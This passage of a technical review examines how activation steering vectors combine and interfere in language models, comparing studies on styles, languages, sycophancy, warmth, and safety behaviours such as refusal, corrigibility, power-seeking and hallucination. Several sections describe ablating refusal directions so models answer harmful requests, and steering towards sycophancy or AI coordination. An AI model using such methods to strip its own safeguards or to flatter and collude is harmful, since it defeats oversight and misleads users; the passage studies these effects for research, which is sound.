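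A mean of five vectors contains each at a fifth of its strength, so weak effects alone would not show interference: they would appear even if the vectors were perfectly independent. But dilution cannot reverse an effect. A reversal requires the other vectors in the mix to change the behaviour, through a cross-effect or an interaction. The sycophancy vector is one possible cause. Its tuned strength for subtraction was 5, and no other vector's was above 2, so it had the largest multiplier in the sum despite having no useful effect on sycophancy itself.

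Injecting the vectors at separate layers worked better. The researchers added one vector at each layer from 11 (myopia) to 15 (immigration) and scaled all five by the same multiplier, between −2 and 2. Myopia and wealth-seeking responded about as well as when each vector was applied alone. Immigration responded only at small multipliers, where agreeableness moved in the wrong direction. The model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points at multipliers of 1 and −1.

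Van der Weij and colleagues suggest that injecting the vectors at separate layers disturbs each vector's pattern less than merging them does. This is plausible, although the residual stream carries each addition forward, so the activation contains all five vectors by layer 15. With separate injection, the layers in between process the earlier additions before the later ones arrive. The fairest comparison is with the plain sum, which also gives every vector a strength of 1. Wealth-seeking responded to separate injection but not to the sum, so the choice of layers probably did help.

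### Two writing styles at once

A larger study found no method that avoids the problem. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) computed 36 vectors for writing styles such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions and emojis. They tuned each vector's layer and strength separately, aiming for the strongest style that kept coherence at 75 or more out of 100. Then they applied the vectors in pairs to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had a language model score each style from 0 to 100.

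The table shows how far the average style score fell from its single-vector level. The first method subtracts one vector's component along the other, then adds both vectors. The unit-vector methods scale both vectors to length one, average them and multiply the result by a fixed number.

| Method | Qwen, change in style score | Qwen, coherence | Llama, change in style score | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
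| Subtract the overlap, then add | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Mean of tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Mean of unit vectors, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Mean of unit vectors, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

The smallest drop, 15.7 points, is more than a fifth of the single-vector score. (The first three rows overlap, because all three methods do the same thing when the two vectors have different tuned layers.)

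Averaging two vectors halves each of them, so dilution again explains part of the loss. It can't explain the losses in the row for different layers, where both vectors kept their full strength. There the styles still weakened by 26.6 and 18.9 points, and coherence fell below 50 in both models, although each vector alone had passed the threshold of 75. Using separate layers therefore didn't fix the problem for these pairs, although it had for wealth-seeking.

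With four vectors, most methods produced outputs with no sign of the requested styles. The unit-vector outputs became more coherent as the number of vectors grew because, at a fixed multiplier, averaging more vectors makes the edit weaker. The average of $n$ perpendicular unit vectors has length $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it shrinks from 0.71 with two vectors to 0.5 with four.

### Language, refusal and conciseness

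Some pairs do combine well. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) combined vectors that set the answer's language, suppress refusals and make answers concise. They tested four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and chose each vector's layer and strength using only that vector's results. Their score is the harmonic mean of the measures for the steered attributes and a rating of the answer's relevance. A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low, so a combination scores well only if it achieves every steered attribute and the answer stays relevant.

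In all four models, steering for language and refusal suppression together scored higher than prompting for the same attributes, on average over languages. Steering for language and conciseness together generally scored lower than prompting, and its scores varied more between languages. Steering for all three scored higher than prompting in every model, but its scores varied the most.

Prompting is an inconsistent baseline here because it controls some behaviors better than others. Models often refuse a harmful request even when the prompt tells them not to, but they easily follow a request for a short answer in German. Steering can therefore beat prompting on the pair that includes refusal and lose on the other pair, even if the vectors combine equally well in both.

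Kang and colleagues explain the difference by geometry. The vectors for the three attributes were nearly orthogonal throughout the network, except that language and conciseness had a slightly positive cosine similarity at late layers. They conjecture that vectors may need to be orthogonal to be combined successfully, and that cosine similarity may predict whether a combination will work. In the larger Qwen model, adding refusal suppression to language steering lowered the score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with the refusal vector at late layers. The researchers call this preliminary support for their conjecture.

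The study's three attributes gave only three pairs of vectors, all nearly perpendicular, so it could not show what happens when vectors overlap strongly. The slight overlap between the language and conciseness vectors appeared at later layers than those where the researchers applied either one. They also compared vectors from the same layer, but when steering, they added the language vector at an earlier layer than the conciseness vector. The layers in between had therefore already processed the language vector's effect before the conciseness vector was added.

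Another possible explanation is the way conciseness is measured. The score is the fraction by which an answer is shorter than the unsteered one, in tokens. If the target language needs 1.5 times as many tokens as English for the same content, an answer with half the content has 75% of the original length and scores 0.25 instead of 0.5. The language vector would then lower the conciseness score without making the answer wordier. Kang and colleagues also mention tokenization as a possible influence.

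Even if the correlation were much stronger, a right angle between two steering vectors would not guarantee that the concepts can be steered independently, because a behaviour can depend on directions other than its own steering vector.

### Activations that grow too large

Deng (2026) proposes in *GEMS* that combinations of steering vectors fail for two separate reasons: the added vectors make the activations too large, and overlapping vectors weaken each other. Deng studied Qwen3.5-4B with vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism, computed for a scenario in which a company handles a public-relations crisis. The vectors overlapped heavily, with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.87.

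Adding all three vectors at 12 consecutive layers made the activations up to 3.4 times their normal length. The probability of the most likely next token fell from 43% to 11%, and the model wrote repetitive nonsense. This supports the idea that the activations had left the range in which the model works, but it doesn't separate the effect of their length from the effect of their direction.

The evidence for mutual weakening is less convincing. When Deng added one vector at a time, the final activation had a cosine of 0.64 to 0.66 with that vector. With all three, the cosines fell to between 0.38 and 0.43. Simple addition predicts no such cancellation. If three vectors of equal length have pairwise cosines of 0.8, the cosine between their sum and any one of them is

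$$\frac{1 + 0.8 + 0.8}{\sqrt{3 + 6 \times 0.8}} \approx 0.93.$$

Vectors that point in similar directions reinforce one another. The lower alignment more likely comes from how the later layers process an abnormally large activation.

Deng's method, GEMS, addresses both proposed causes. It edits the output $d$ of the attention step and leaves the MLP's output alone. At each layer, it converts the steering vectors into unit vectors $e_1, e_2, e_3$ at right angles to one another and to $d$. It then moves the attention output towards

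$$d' = \lVert d \rVert \left( w_0 \hat d + w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + w_3 e_3 \right), \qquad w_0^2 + w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2 = 1.$$

The output keeps its original length because the squared weights sum to 1. The edit is strongest in the middle of the 12 layers and weakens towards both ends.

Deng tested whether the model could still reason with the three irrelevant vectors active by giving it the first 50 problems of GSM8K, a set of school math questions. Several versions of the method each had one component changed.

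| Version | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| No steering | 46 |
| GEMS, three vectors | 49 |
| GEMS, accountability only | 48 |
| GEMS, minimalism only | 46 |
| GEMS, overlap between vectors left in | 46 |
| GEMS, equal strength at all 12 layers | 48 |
| GEMS, applied to the whole layer's output | 2 |
| Ordinary addition of three vectors | 2 |

With 50 problems, the collapses to 2 are informative but the differences between 46 and 49 are not. Leaving the overlap in did not cause a collapse, so overlapping vectors can't be what destroys the model's ability to reason. Applying GEMS to the whole layer's output did cause a collapse, even though that version still controlled both length and overlap. Deng's two causes are therefore incomplete, or at least addressing them is not enough without intervening in the right place. No version removed only the control of length, so the experiment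 doesn't show how much that control contributes.

GEMS also changes the attention output only slightly. Deng's weights for the three vectors were 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, which leaves a weight of 0.989 for the original output. This rotates the output by at most about 9 degrees, so it is not very surprising that the model could still do arithmetic.

The overlap did affect how much each of the three vectors contributed. With orthogonalisation, the change in the activation after the last edited layer had components of 0.72, 0.41 and 0.30 along the three perpendicular directions. Without it, they were 1.31, 0.29 and 0.27, so one direction dominated.

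Deng reports no behaviour scores for empathy, accountability or minimalism under the combined edit. The closest evidence is a check of the 50 tokens that each vector promoted most when applied alone. With three vectors active, those tokens became more likely on 58% (for empathy) to 88% of prompts across two scenarios, compared with an average of 48% for random vectors. Some of the vectors' effect on these tokens survives the combination, but this doesn't show that a reader would notice all three traits in the answers.

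### Correlated trait vectors

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on overlap between steering vectors. They worked mostly with Llama 2 7B Chat and behaviours relevant to the safety of advanced AI, including power-seeking, willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, and corrigibility. Some of the vectors for these behaviours are strongly correlated, such as those for power-seeking and coordination, which have a cosine similarity of 0.87.

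Their measure of interference, sensitivity, is close to the behavioural definition of independence given earlier. They fix the strength of vector A, vary the strength of vector B from −2 to 2, and take the standard deviation of behaviour A's score, which is the gap between the model's logits for the matching and non-matching answers. They then average this standard deviation over A's strengths. A sensitivity of zero would mean that behaviour A is independent of vector B within the tested range.

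These data are a better test of Kang and colleagues' conjecture because the cosines range from 0.03 to 0.87. Scores vary more for some behaviours than for others, so comparisons should be between rows with the same measured behaviour.

| Measured behaviour | Second vector | Cosine | Sensitivity with ordinary addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth-seeking | Myopia | 0.03 | 0.571 |
| Wealth-seeking | Corrigibility | 0.30 | 0.586 |
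| Wealth-seeking | Coordination | 0.62 | 0.757 |
| Wealth-seeking | Power-seeking | 0.73 | 0.776 |
| Corrigibility | Wealth-seeking | 0.30 | 1.290 |
| Corrigibility | Power-seeking | 0.75 | 2.137 |
| Corrigibility | Coordination | 0.81 | 2.221 |

For both behaviours, interference rises with the cosine between the vectors, so the conjecture is partly right. But the myopia vector, which is almost perpendicular to the wealth-seeking vector, disturbed wealth-seeking about three quarters as much as the power-seeking vector did. A developer could use the cosine to decide which pairs to worry about first, but a low cosine doesn't rule out interference.

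Ogasawara and colleagues propose two changes. Ordinary addition pushes every activation the same distance along a unit vector $u$, wherever it started. Their "parameterized" steering moves each activation until its component along $u$ reaches a chosen target $t$:

$$h' = h + (t - u \cdot h)\,u.$$

Directional ablation is the case $t = 0$, so the result of this method also depends on the order in which the directions are set. For example, let $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, start from the activation $(1, 1)$, and aim for a component of 3 along $u$ and 0 along $v$. Setting $u$ first and then $v$ gives $(1.44, -1.08)$, whose component along $u$ is 1.44 instead of 3. The opposite order gives $(3, -0.12)$, whose component along $v$ is 1.70 instead of 0.

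The other change, which removes this order effect, is to write the activation as $h = au + bv + r$ and set $a$ and $b$ instead of the components along $u$ and $v$. With these same coordinates, almost any two vectors pass the symmetry test at the edited layer. In the example, setting $a = 3$ and $b = 0$ gives $(3, 0)$ in either order. However, $(3, 0)$ still has a component of 1.8 along $v$, so if behaviour B depends on that component, setting $b$ to zero doesn't neutralise B. Getting components of 3 along $u$ and 0 along $v$ requires solving for both together, which gives $(3, -2.25)$.

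The measurements show the same limitation. These are averages over the ten most strongly correlated combinations:

| Method | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 1.508 |
| Setting components, measured behaviour first | 0.975 |
| Setting components, measured behaviour second | 0.355 |
| Setting coordinates $a$ and $b$, either order | 0.827 |

Setting a value causes less interference than pushing. The researchers prove that switching to the coordinates $a$ and $b$ makes the order irrelevant, but the switch doesn't reduce the interference further. Without it, one of the two behaviours has to be steered first, and their average sensitivity is 0.665, lower than 0.827.

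The researchers also checked how far a behaviour can still move while the second vector is active. With the second vector at strength 1, the measured score moved over an average range of 1.79 with ordinary addition and 3.51 with the new method. At −1, the ranges were 1.55 and 3.22. In a replication on Qwen3-8B, the new method gave a wider range than ordinary addition with the second vector at −1 (0.69 against 0.54) but a narrower one at 1 (0.38 against 0.62). In the worst case, steering towards power-seeking left coordination almost impossible to adjust, with a range of 0.02 instead of 1.08.

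### Strengths that depend on the context

Another possible cause is that researchers tune each vector's strength while no other vector is active. Adding a second vector changes the activations that later layers receive, so the tuned strength may no longer be right. The strength may also be wrong for particular prompts, for instance when the answer already shows the desired trait.

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, tested this by keeping the steering vectors fixed and letting their strengths vary. Each vector has a gate at every layer, a small linear function that computes the strength from the current activation:

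$$\alpha_\ell = w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell.$$

The researchers first train the gates for each attribute separately, then train the gates for two attributes together, with both vectors active, on example answers that show both attributes. They test 126 pairs on nine models. Each pair combines one of nine languages with one of 14 behavioural directions, such as more or less formal, or more or less toxic. The score is again a harmonic mean, out of 100.

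| Method | Average score on pairs |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

Gates also outperformed constant strengths on single attributes, in all nine models, by 1.3 to 21.9 points, so part of their advantage is not specific to combining vectors. The further rise from 64.8 to 82.5 depends on training with both vectors active. This comparison does not separate the effect of the jointly trained gates adapting to each other from the effect of their extra training on the exact combination tested.

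Most of the vectors had low cosine similarity to one another, but constant strengths still gave poor results. This is further evidence that nearly perpendicular vectors do not reliably combine well.

The clearest sign of an interaction comes from tests of general knowledge and reasoning on two of the Llama models. Average accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one vector at constant strength and 41.6% with two. If the 8.4-point loss from one vector doubled with two, accuracy would be about 54%, which is 12 points above the observed figure. With gates, accuracy was 68.1% with one vector and 63.9% with two, within 2 points of what doubling the loss would predict. These comparisons are rough because the averages for one and two vectors cover different mixes of attributes, but the gap at constant strength is large.

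Training the gates together coordinates the vectors rather than making them independent. Before joint training on Llama 3.1 8B, the two strengths had the same sign in 71% of cases. Afterwards they did in only 39%, and both vectors tended to be strong at the same moments. Gurgurov and colleagues also report that the length of the combined edit was 79% of the two strengths added together, up from 77% with separately trained gates, and interpret the rise as less cancellation. But this percentage is a weak measure of interference, because two perpendicular vectors of equal strength give 71% with no cancellation, and the percentage rises whenever one vector is much stronger than the other.

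A developer can train gates for each attribute once, but coordinating them requires joint training on each combination that users might want. This brings back part of the problem that made fine-tuning unattractive, although gates are much smaller than a model. None of the experiments paired two safety behaviours. Every pair included a language, and every triple combined a language, a style and a safety behaviour.

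Several other methods change a different part of the procedure:

- Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, compute the vectors one after another, training each on a mixture of normal activations and activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted.
- Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, learn all the vectors together, with a gate that picks out the relevant tokens and a penalty on overlap between vectors.
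- Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, replace vectors with conceptors, matrices that preserve some directions and damp others, and combine them with operations modelled on the logical AND and NOT.
- Radevski and colleagues' steering tokens act on the input instead of the activations.

### Telling interaction from cross-effect

Separating an interaction from a cross-effect requires four scores for behaviour A: without steering, with vector A alone, with vector B alone, and with both. Most of these experiments omit the score with vector B alone.

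| Study | Vector A alone, scored on A | Vector B alone, scored on A | Combined edit, scored on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Weij and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Subbiah and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deng | Mathematics only, two of three vectors | No | Mathematics only |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a single AND matrix |
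| Ogasawara and colleagues, sycophancy and warmth | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AND matrix keeps only the directions that both concepts share, so using it is different from applying two edits. This leaves sycophancy and warmth as the only pair of steering vectors with a complete set of scores.

Ogasawara and colleagues chose warmth and sycophancy with therapy in mind, where a model should be kind to patients without agreeing with everything they say. They built the warmth vector from pairs of answers meant to have the same content but very different tones, so that the vector would not also capture agreement. They tried to equalise the lengths too, but length still partly predicted which answer was warm. They then steered against sycophancy and towards warmth. The scores are percentages, and a higher score means more of the behaviour.

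| Behaviour | Unsteered | Against sycophancy | Towards warmth | Both, ordinary addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 85.0 | 46.0 | 84.5 | 51.5 |
| Warmth | 61.5 | 26.5 | 66.0 | 30.0 |

Steering against sycophancy lowered warmth by 35 points, while steering towards warmth lowered sycophancy by only half a point. For warmth, the interaction is

$$30.0 - 26.5 - 66.0 + 61.5 = -1.0,$$

which is almost nothing. The warmth vector added 4.5 points by itself and 3.5 points alongside the sycophancy vector, so it worked nearly as well as before. The combination failed because of a one-way cross-effect that was far too large for the warmth vector to offset.

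The interaction for sycophancy is $51.5 - 46.0 - 84.5 + 85.0 = 6.0$, so the two vectors together reduced sycophancy by 6 points less than the sum of their separate effects. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests that the test had about 200 questions. With so few, an interaction of 6 points could be noise.

Setting the coordinates $a$ and $b$ raised warmth under joint steering from 30.0 to 43.0, still 18.5 points below its unsteered level, and left sycophancy at 51.5. The researchers also report a warmth of 42.0 for ordinary addition in the new coordinates. The change of coordinates can't explain this 12-point gain, because raising $a$ by some amount is the same edit as adding that amount of $u$. The gain must come from some other difference between the two runs, perhaps in how the researchers scaled the strengths.

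Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that the remaining loss comes from the data. When they plotted the training examples along the two vectors, hardly any fell in the region for answers that are warm but not sycophantic, even after the change of coordinates. A developer can detect the problem without joint steering by scoring warmth while steering against sycophancy alone.

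## Side effects of steering one safety behaviour on others

Scoring many behaviours while steering only one takes far fewer runs than testing combinations of vectors, so researchers have done it on a larger scale. Their results vary widely. Steering for one safety behaviour has changed sycophancy, moral judgement and political answers, but one team steered each of three behaviours (two kinds of agreement, and praise) with little effect on the other two. These experiments apply one vector at a time, so they measure how steering one behaviour affects others but cannot detect interactions between vectors.

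### Nine perspectives and two scores

SteeringSafety, which Siu and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, is the broadest test of safety behaviours. It groups 18 datasets into nine perspectives.

| Perspective | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Whether the model declines clearly harmful requests |
| Implicit bias | Demographic stereotyping in multiple-choice questions |
| Explicit bias | Agreement with toxic statements about a group |
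| Intrinsic hallucination | Answers that contradict a supplied text, or that ignore its gaps and contradictions |
| Extrinsic hallucination | False answers to factual questions based on Wikipedia |
| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, favouring certain products, posing as human, prolonging the conversation |
| Reasoning | Simple, expert-level and long-document questions |
| Epistemic integrity | Belief in common misconceptions, and altering an opinion when asked to rephrase it |
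| Normative judgement | Choices in short moral dilemmas, and political leaning |

The researchers steered three main models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, towards five goals: suppressing refusal, reducing each kind of hallucination and reducing each kind of bias. Suppressing refusal makes a model less safe, but they included it to test how robust safety training is. They did not try increasing refusal because earlier work had found that this makes a model refuse everything.

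They compared five methods:

- DIM ablates a difference-of-means direction at every layer.
- ACE uses the same kind of direction at one layer, but sets the component along it to its average on the contrasting examples instead of to zero.
- CAA adds a difference-of-means vector at one layer, following Panickssery and colleagues.
- PCA adds the direction along which the activations for both sets of examples vary most.
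- LAT finds a similar direction from differences between random pairs of activations and adds vectors at several layers.

Let $y_d$ be the unsteered score on dataset $d$ and $y'_d$ the steered score, both between 0 and 1. If $P$ is the set of datasets for the steered perspective and $Q$ the set of all the others, the two summary measures are

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P} \frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{d \in Q} (y'_d - y_d)^2}.$$

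Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, so raising a score from 0.60 to 0.80, where the maximum is 1, gives an effectiveness of 0.5. When the goal is to suppress refusal, the score is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Entanglement is the root mean square of the changes in the scores for other behaviours. If three of these scores change by −0.10, 0.02 and 0, entanglement is about 0.06.

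Squaring removes the sign, so improvements count as entanglement too. Averaging can also make a serious side effect look small. If one of 16 scores falls by 80 points and the rest don't change, entanglement is only 20 points.

### Sycophancy, morality and politics

In the worst cases, steering worsened social behaviours by 76%, and suppressing refusal lowered the morality score by 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model. Gemma's answers moved left and Llama's moved right.

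The averages are much smaller. The table shows entanglement in percentage points, without the political questions, where neither direction counts as better.

| Scores affected | Suppressing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
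| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Most of this entanglement was harmful. Of 990 changes, 515 made the model worse and 343 made it better. The harmful changes were also larger, accounting for 84.3% of the sum of squared changes. The one exception was suppressing refusal, which improved epistemic integrity more than it harmed it.

Refusal was the easiest behaviour to suppress, and the two ablation methods suppressed it quite selectively, with effectiveness 4.6 to 9.7 times their entanglement. The best ratio for hallucination was 1.76. The first column therefore doesn't show that refusal is the hardest behaviour to isolate. These ratios can also mislead, because a weak edit with tiny side effects can score highly. One method reached 8.4 for bias in Qwen, although no attempt to reduce bias reached an effectiveness of 20%.

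The small numbers for refusal in the top row are also less reassuring than they look. The unsteered models answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, so the test could detect a weakening of refusal but hardly any strengthening.

Some of the other scores are rough. A language model judged each social behaviour on about 110 prompts, and Siu and colleagues advise reading those results as trends. On the political questions, Llama gave no valid answer in 67% of cases under standard steering, so the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the two options. This means a reported shift to the political right may not appear in the text Llama writes.

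Different methods had different side effects, even with the same model and goal. Steering Llama against extrinsic hallucination with PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, but doing so with CAA increased it. A further experiment tested steering models towards better moral choices. Two methods that worked well on Llama also reduced intrinsic hallucination but increased extrinsic hallucination and both kinds of bias.

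Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition could explain these side effects. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so unrelated concepts have to share neurons and moving one also moves others. They present this only as a hypothesis. Confirming it would require finding the shared components behind a particular side effect and showing that the steering vector acts on them.

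### Filters and conditional steering

Siu and colleagues normally rejected any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's output on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Without the 0.1 limit, steering affected refusal and hallucination more, but entanglement often more than doubled.

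Conditional steering replaces the filter with a gate that compares the prompt's activation with a stored reference and applies the edit only to the kind of prompt it is meant for. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering, and entanglement was close to the filtered level. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting and added little entanglement. It did worse for bias, because questions about bias look so similar to ordinary instructions that the gate often applied the edit when it should not have.

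A gate lowers the average side effect by leaving most other prompts alone, but it doesn't make the steering vector more selective. When a user insists on a wrong potassium value, the same message could lead to both sycophancy and hallucination, so an open gate would still allow any side effect of steering one on the other. Gating also did not always protect other prompts. With conditional steering against intrinsic hallucination, Llama still became more willing to answer harmful requests, more explicitly biased and less moral.

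The trade-off between a strong effect and small side effects seems to be general. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. They measured fluency, knowledge, mathematics, refusal, bias and truthfulness at different strengths, and found that side effects generally grew with the target effect. No activation steering method produced a stronger target effect than their main prompting method without also causing larger side effects overall. A fair comparison of two vectors therefore requires setting their strengths so that they affect their own targets equally, which few studies of safety behaviours do.

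### Cross-effects among 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested how common cross-effects are. They computed difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours in two Gemma models and one Qwen model, and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed their own behaviour. For each vector, they steered the model at five strengths on 96 prompts and had another model score every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. They fitted a line to the scores to measure the cross-effect over the vector's working range.

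Steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the other in 33% to 50% of pairs, depending on the model. The median size of these effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for steering along random directions. The remaining pairs may also interact, because the design could not detect effects below about 0.1 points.

Many of these effects follow one pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, which accounts for about 64% of the variance. For example, steering for initiative also tends to produce longer explanations and more scaffolding. The pattern involves more than length, since answer length alone explains at most 19% of the cross-effects. Removing the pattern left about half of the significant effects much the same. Still, a safety vector that seems to affect a dozen other behaviours may have only one underlying side effect, which a developer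 could try to correct directly.

Ong and colleagues also found many pairs of behaviours whose effects on each other have opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs. The angle between two steering vectors cannot predict this difference because it is the same whichever vector one applies. Measures of similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in how steering one behaviour affected another.

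### Agreement and praise

The clearest case of separation involves behaviours that people often group together as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three behaviours: sycophantic agreement, which repeats a user's false claim; genuine agreement, which repeats a true one; and sycophantic praise, which flatters the user whether or not the claim is true. A model that calls the user brilliant and agrees that 18 − 12 is 5 shows both sycophantic behaviours.

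The examples use arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, such as which country a city is in. Each problem appears in all four combinations of a correct or incorrect user claim and an answer with or without praise, so correctness does not confound the praise vector. The examples also include neutral remarks, such as calling a question "passable", which are meant to keep the praise vector from simply responding to any comment on the user or the question.

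The experiment included only questions that the model could answer reliably, to avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy. The right answer had to be at least 2.7 times as likely as the next best one, and at least 80% of 50 sampled answers had to be correct.

They then steered three models. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over all layers at which they tried the vector.

| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
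|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

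In Qwen3-30B, the larger Qwen model, the side effects were about 5% of the main effects. In Llama, they reached 20% for praise and 29% for genuine agreement. The 20% figure is close to the 18% that Feng and colleagues found for nervousness and carelessness, whose vectors overlap strongly. It is therefore fair to call the behaviours independently steerable in Qwen3-30B, but the term overstates their independence in Llama.

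The evidence for separating the two kinds of agreement is weaker than the table suggests. Because of the filter on questions, the unsteered model already agreed with nearly every true claim and hardly any false ones. The researchers steered towards sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement. Now suppose that both vectors simply made the model more agreeable in general. Adding such a vector would make the model accept false claims, but genuine agreement could not rise because it was already at its maximum. Subtracting it would make the model reject true claims, but sycophantic agreement could not fall below zero. A single agreeableness vector could therefore have produced the same pattern as two independent ones. (The results do rule out a vector that merely causes wrong answers, since that would have lowered genuine agreement.)

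Vennemeyer and colleagues also ran a harder test that left more room for change, applying the same method to Qwen3-30B on 2,451 prompts about common misconceptions, without the filter. The unsteered model agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in 6.2%. Adding the vector for sycophantic agreement raised agreement with false claims by 2.9 points and with true claims by 0.1. Adding the vector for genuine agreement raised agreement with true claims by 2.9 points and with false claims by 0.9. Because agreement with true claims had room to rise by 2.9 points, the rise of only 0.1 under the sycophantic vector is evidence of separation, although all the effects are small.

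The model's activations support the same conclusion. In early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. The pattern recurred in four other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. This suggests that models represent agreement first and whether the claim is true only in later layers, so whether a developer can steer the two kinds of agreement separately may depend on the layer.

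The separation was less complete in conversations where a user kept pressing a false belief. The vector for sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the other vector. But both vectors increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 for the first and 0.10 for the second.

### A hallucination vector that changed refusal

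Steering during training can also affect other safety behaviours. In preventative steering, a developer fine-tunes a model on data that show an unwanted trait and adds the vector for that trait throughout. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. The developer removes the vector before using the model. Earlier work recommended this method because it preserves general knowledge, but had not tested its effect on refusal.

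Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, did so in November 2026 for sycophancy and hallucination vectors in three models. These are their results for hallucination, where harmful compliance is the success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

| Model | Harmful compliance, no vector in training | Harmful compliance, vector at strength 3 | Hallucination score at strength 3 |
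|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

A vector meant to prevent hallucination lowered harmful compliance by 39 to 85 points, while the hallucination score fell by at most 30 points. Most of the change in refusal occurred at steering strengths where the hallucination score was still above 96%. General knowledge and coherence barely changed, so the usual checks would have missed the effect.

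This welcome side effect may have little to do with a link between the two concepts. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have damaged refusal. Without any vector, harmful compliance was 43 to 53 points higher after training on these data than after training on the sycophancy data. The vector may have made the model learn less from the data, including the part that damaged refusal. Adding a random vector of the same length during training would have tested this, but the audit did not include that control. Tang and colleagues also did not measure refusal when they applied the vector after training. The hallucination score may also have been too close to its ceiling to show a moderate improvement.

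SteeringSafety found that steering against hallucination changed refusal by 0.8 points. This is compatible with the improvement in refusal that Tang and colleagues saw. The models in SteeringSafety already refused nearly everything before steering, so a similar improvement could not have shown up.

Results varied across measures of refusal. On another set of unsafe prompts, the two Qwen models still complied in roughly 25–43% of cases at higher strengths. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction depended on the test. In the larger Qwen model, harmful compliance did not change overall on HarmBench, fell from 67% to 61% on a second benchmark, and rose from 42% to 59% on a third. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

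### Couplings learned from documents

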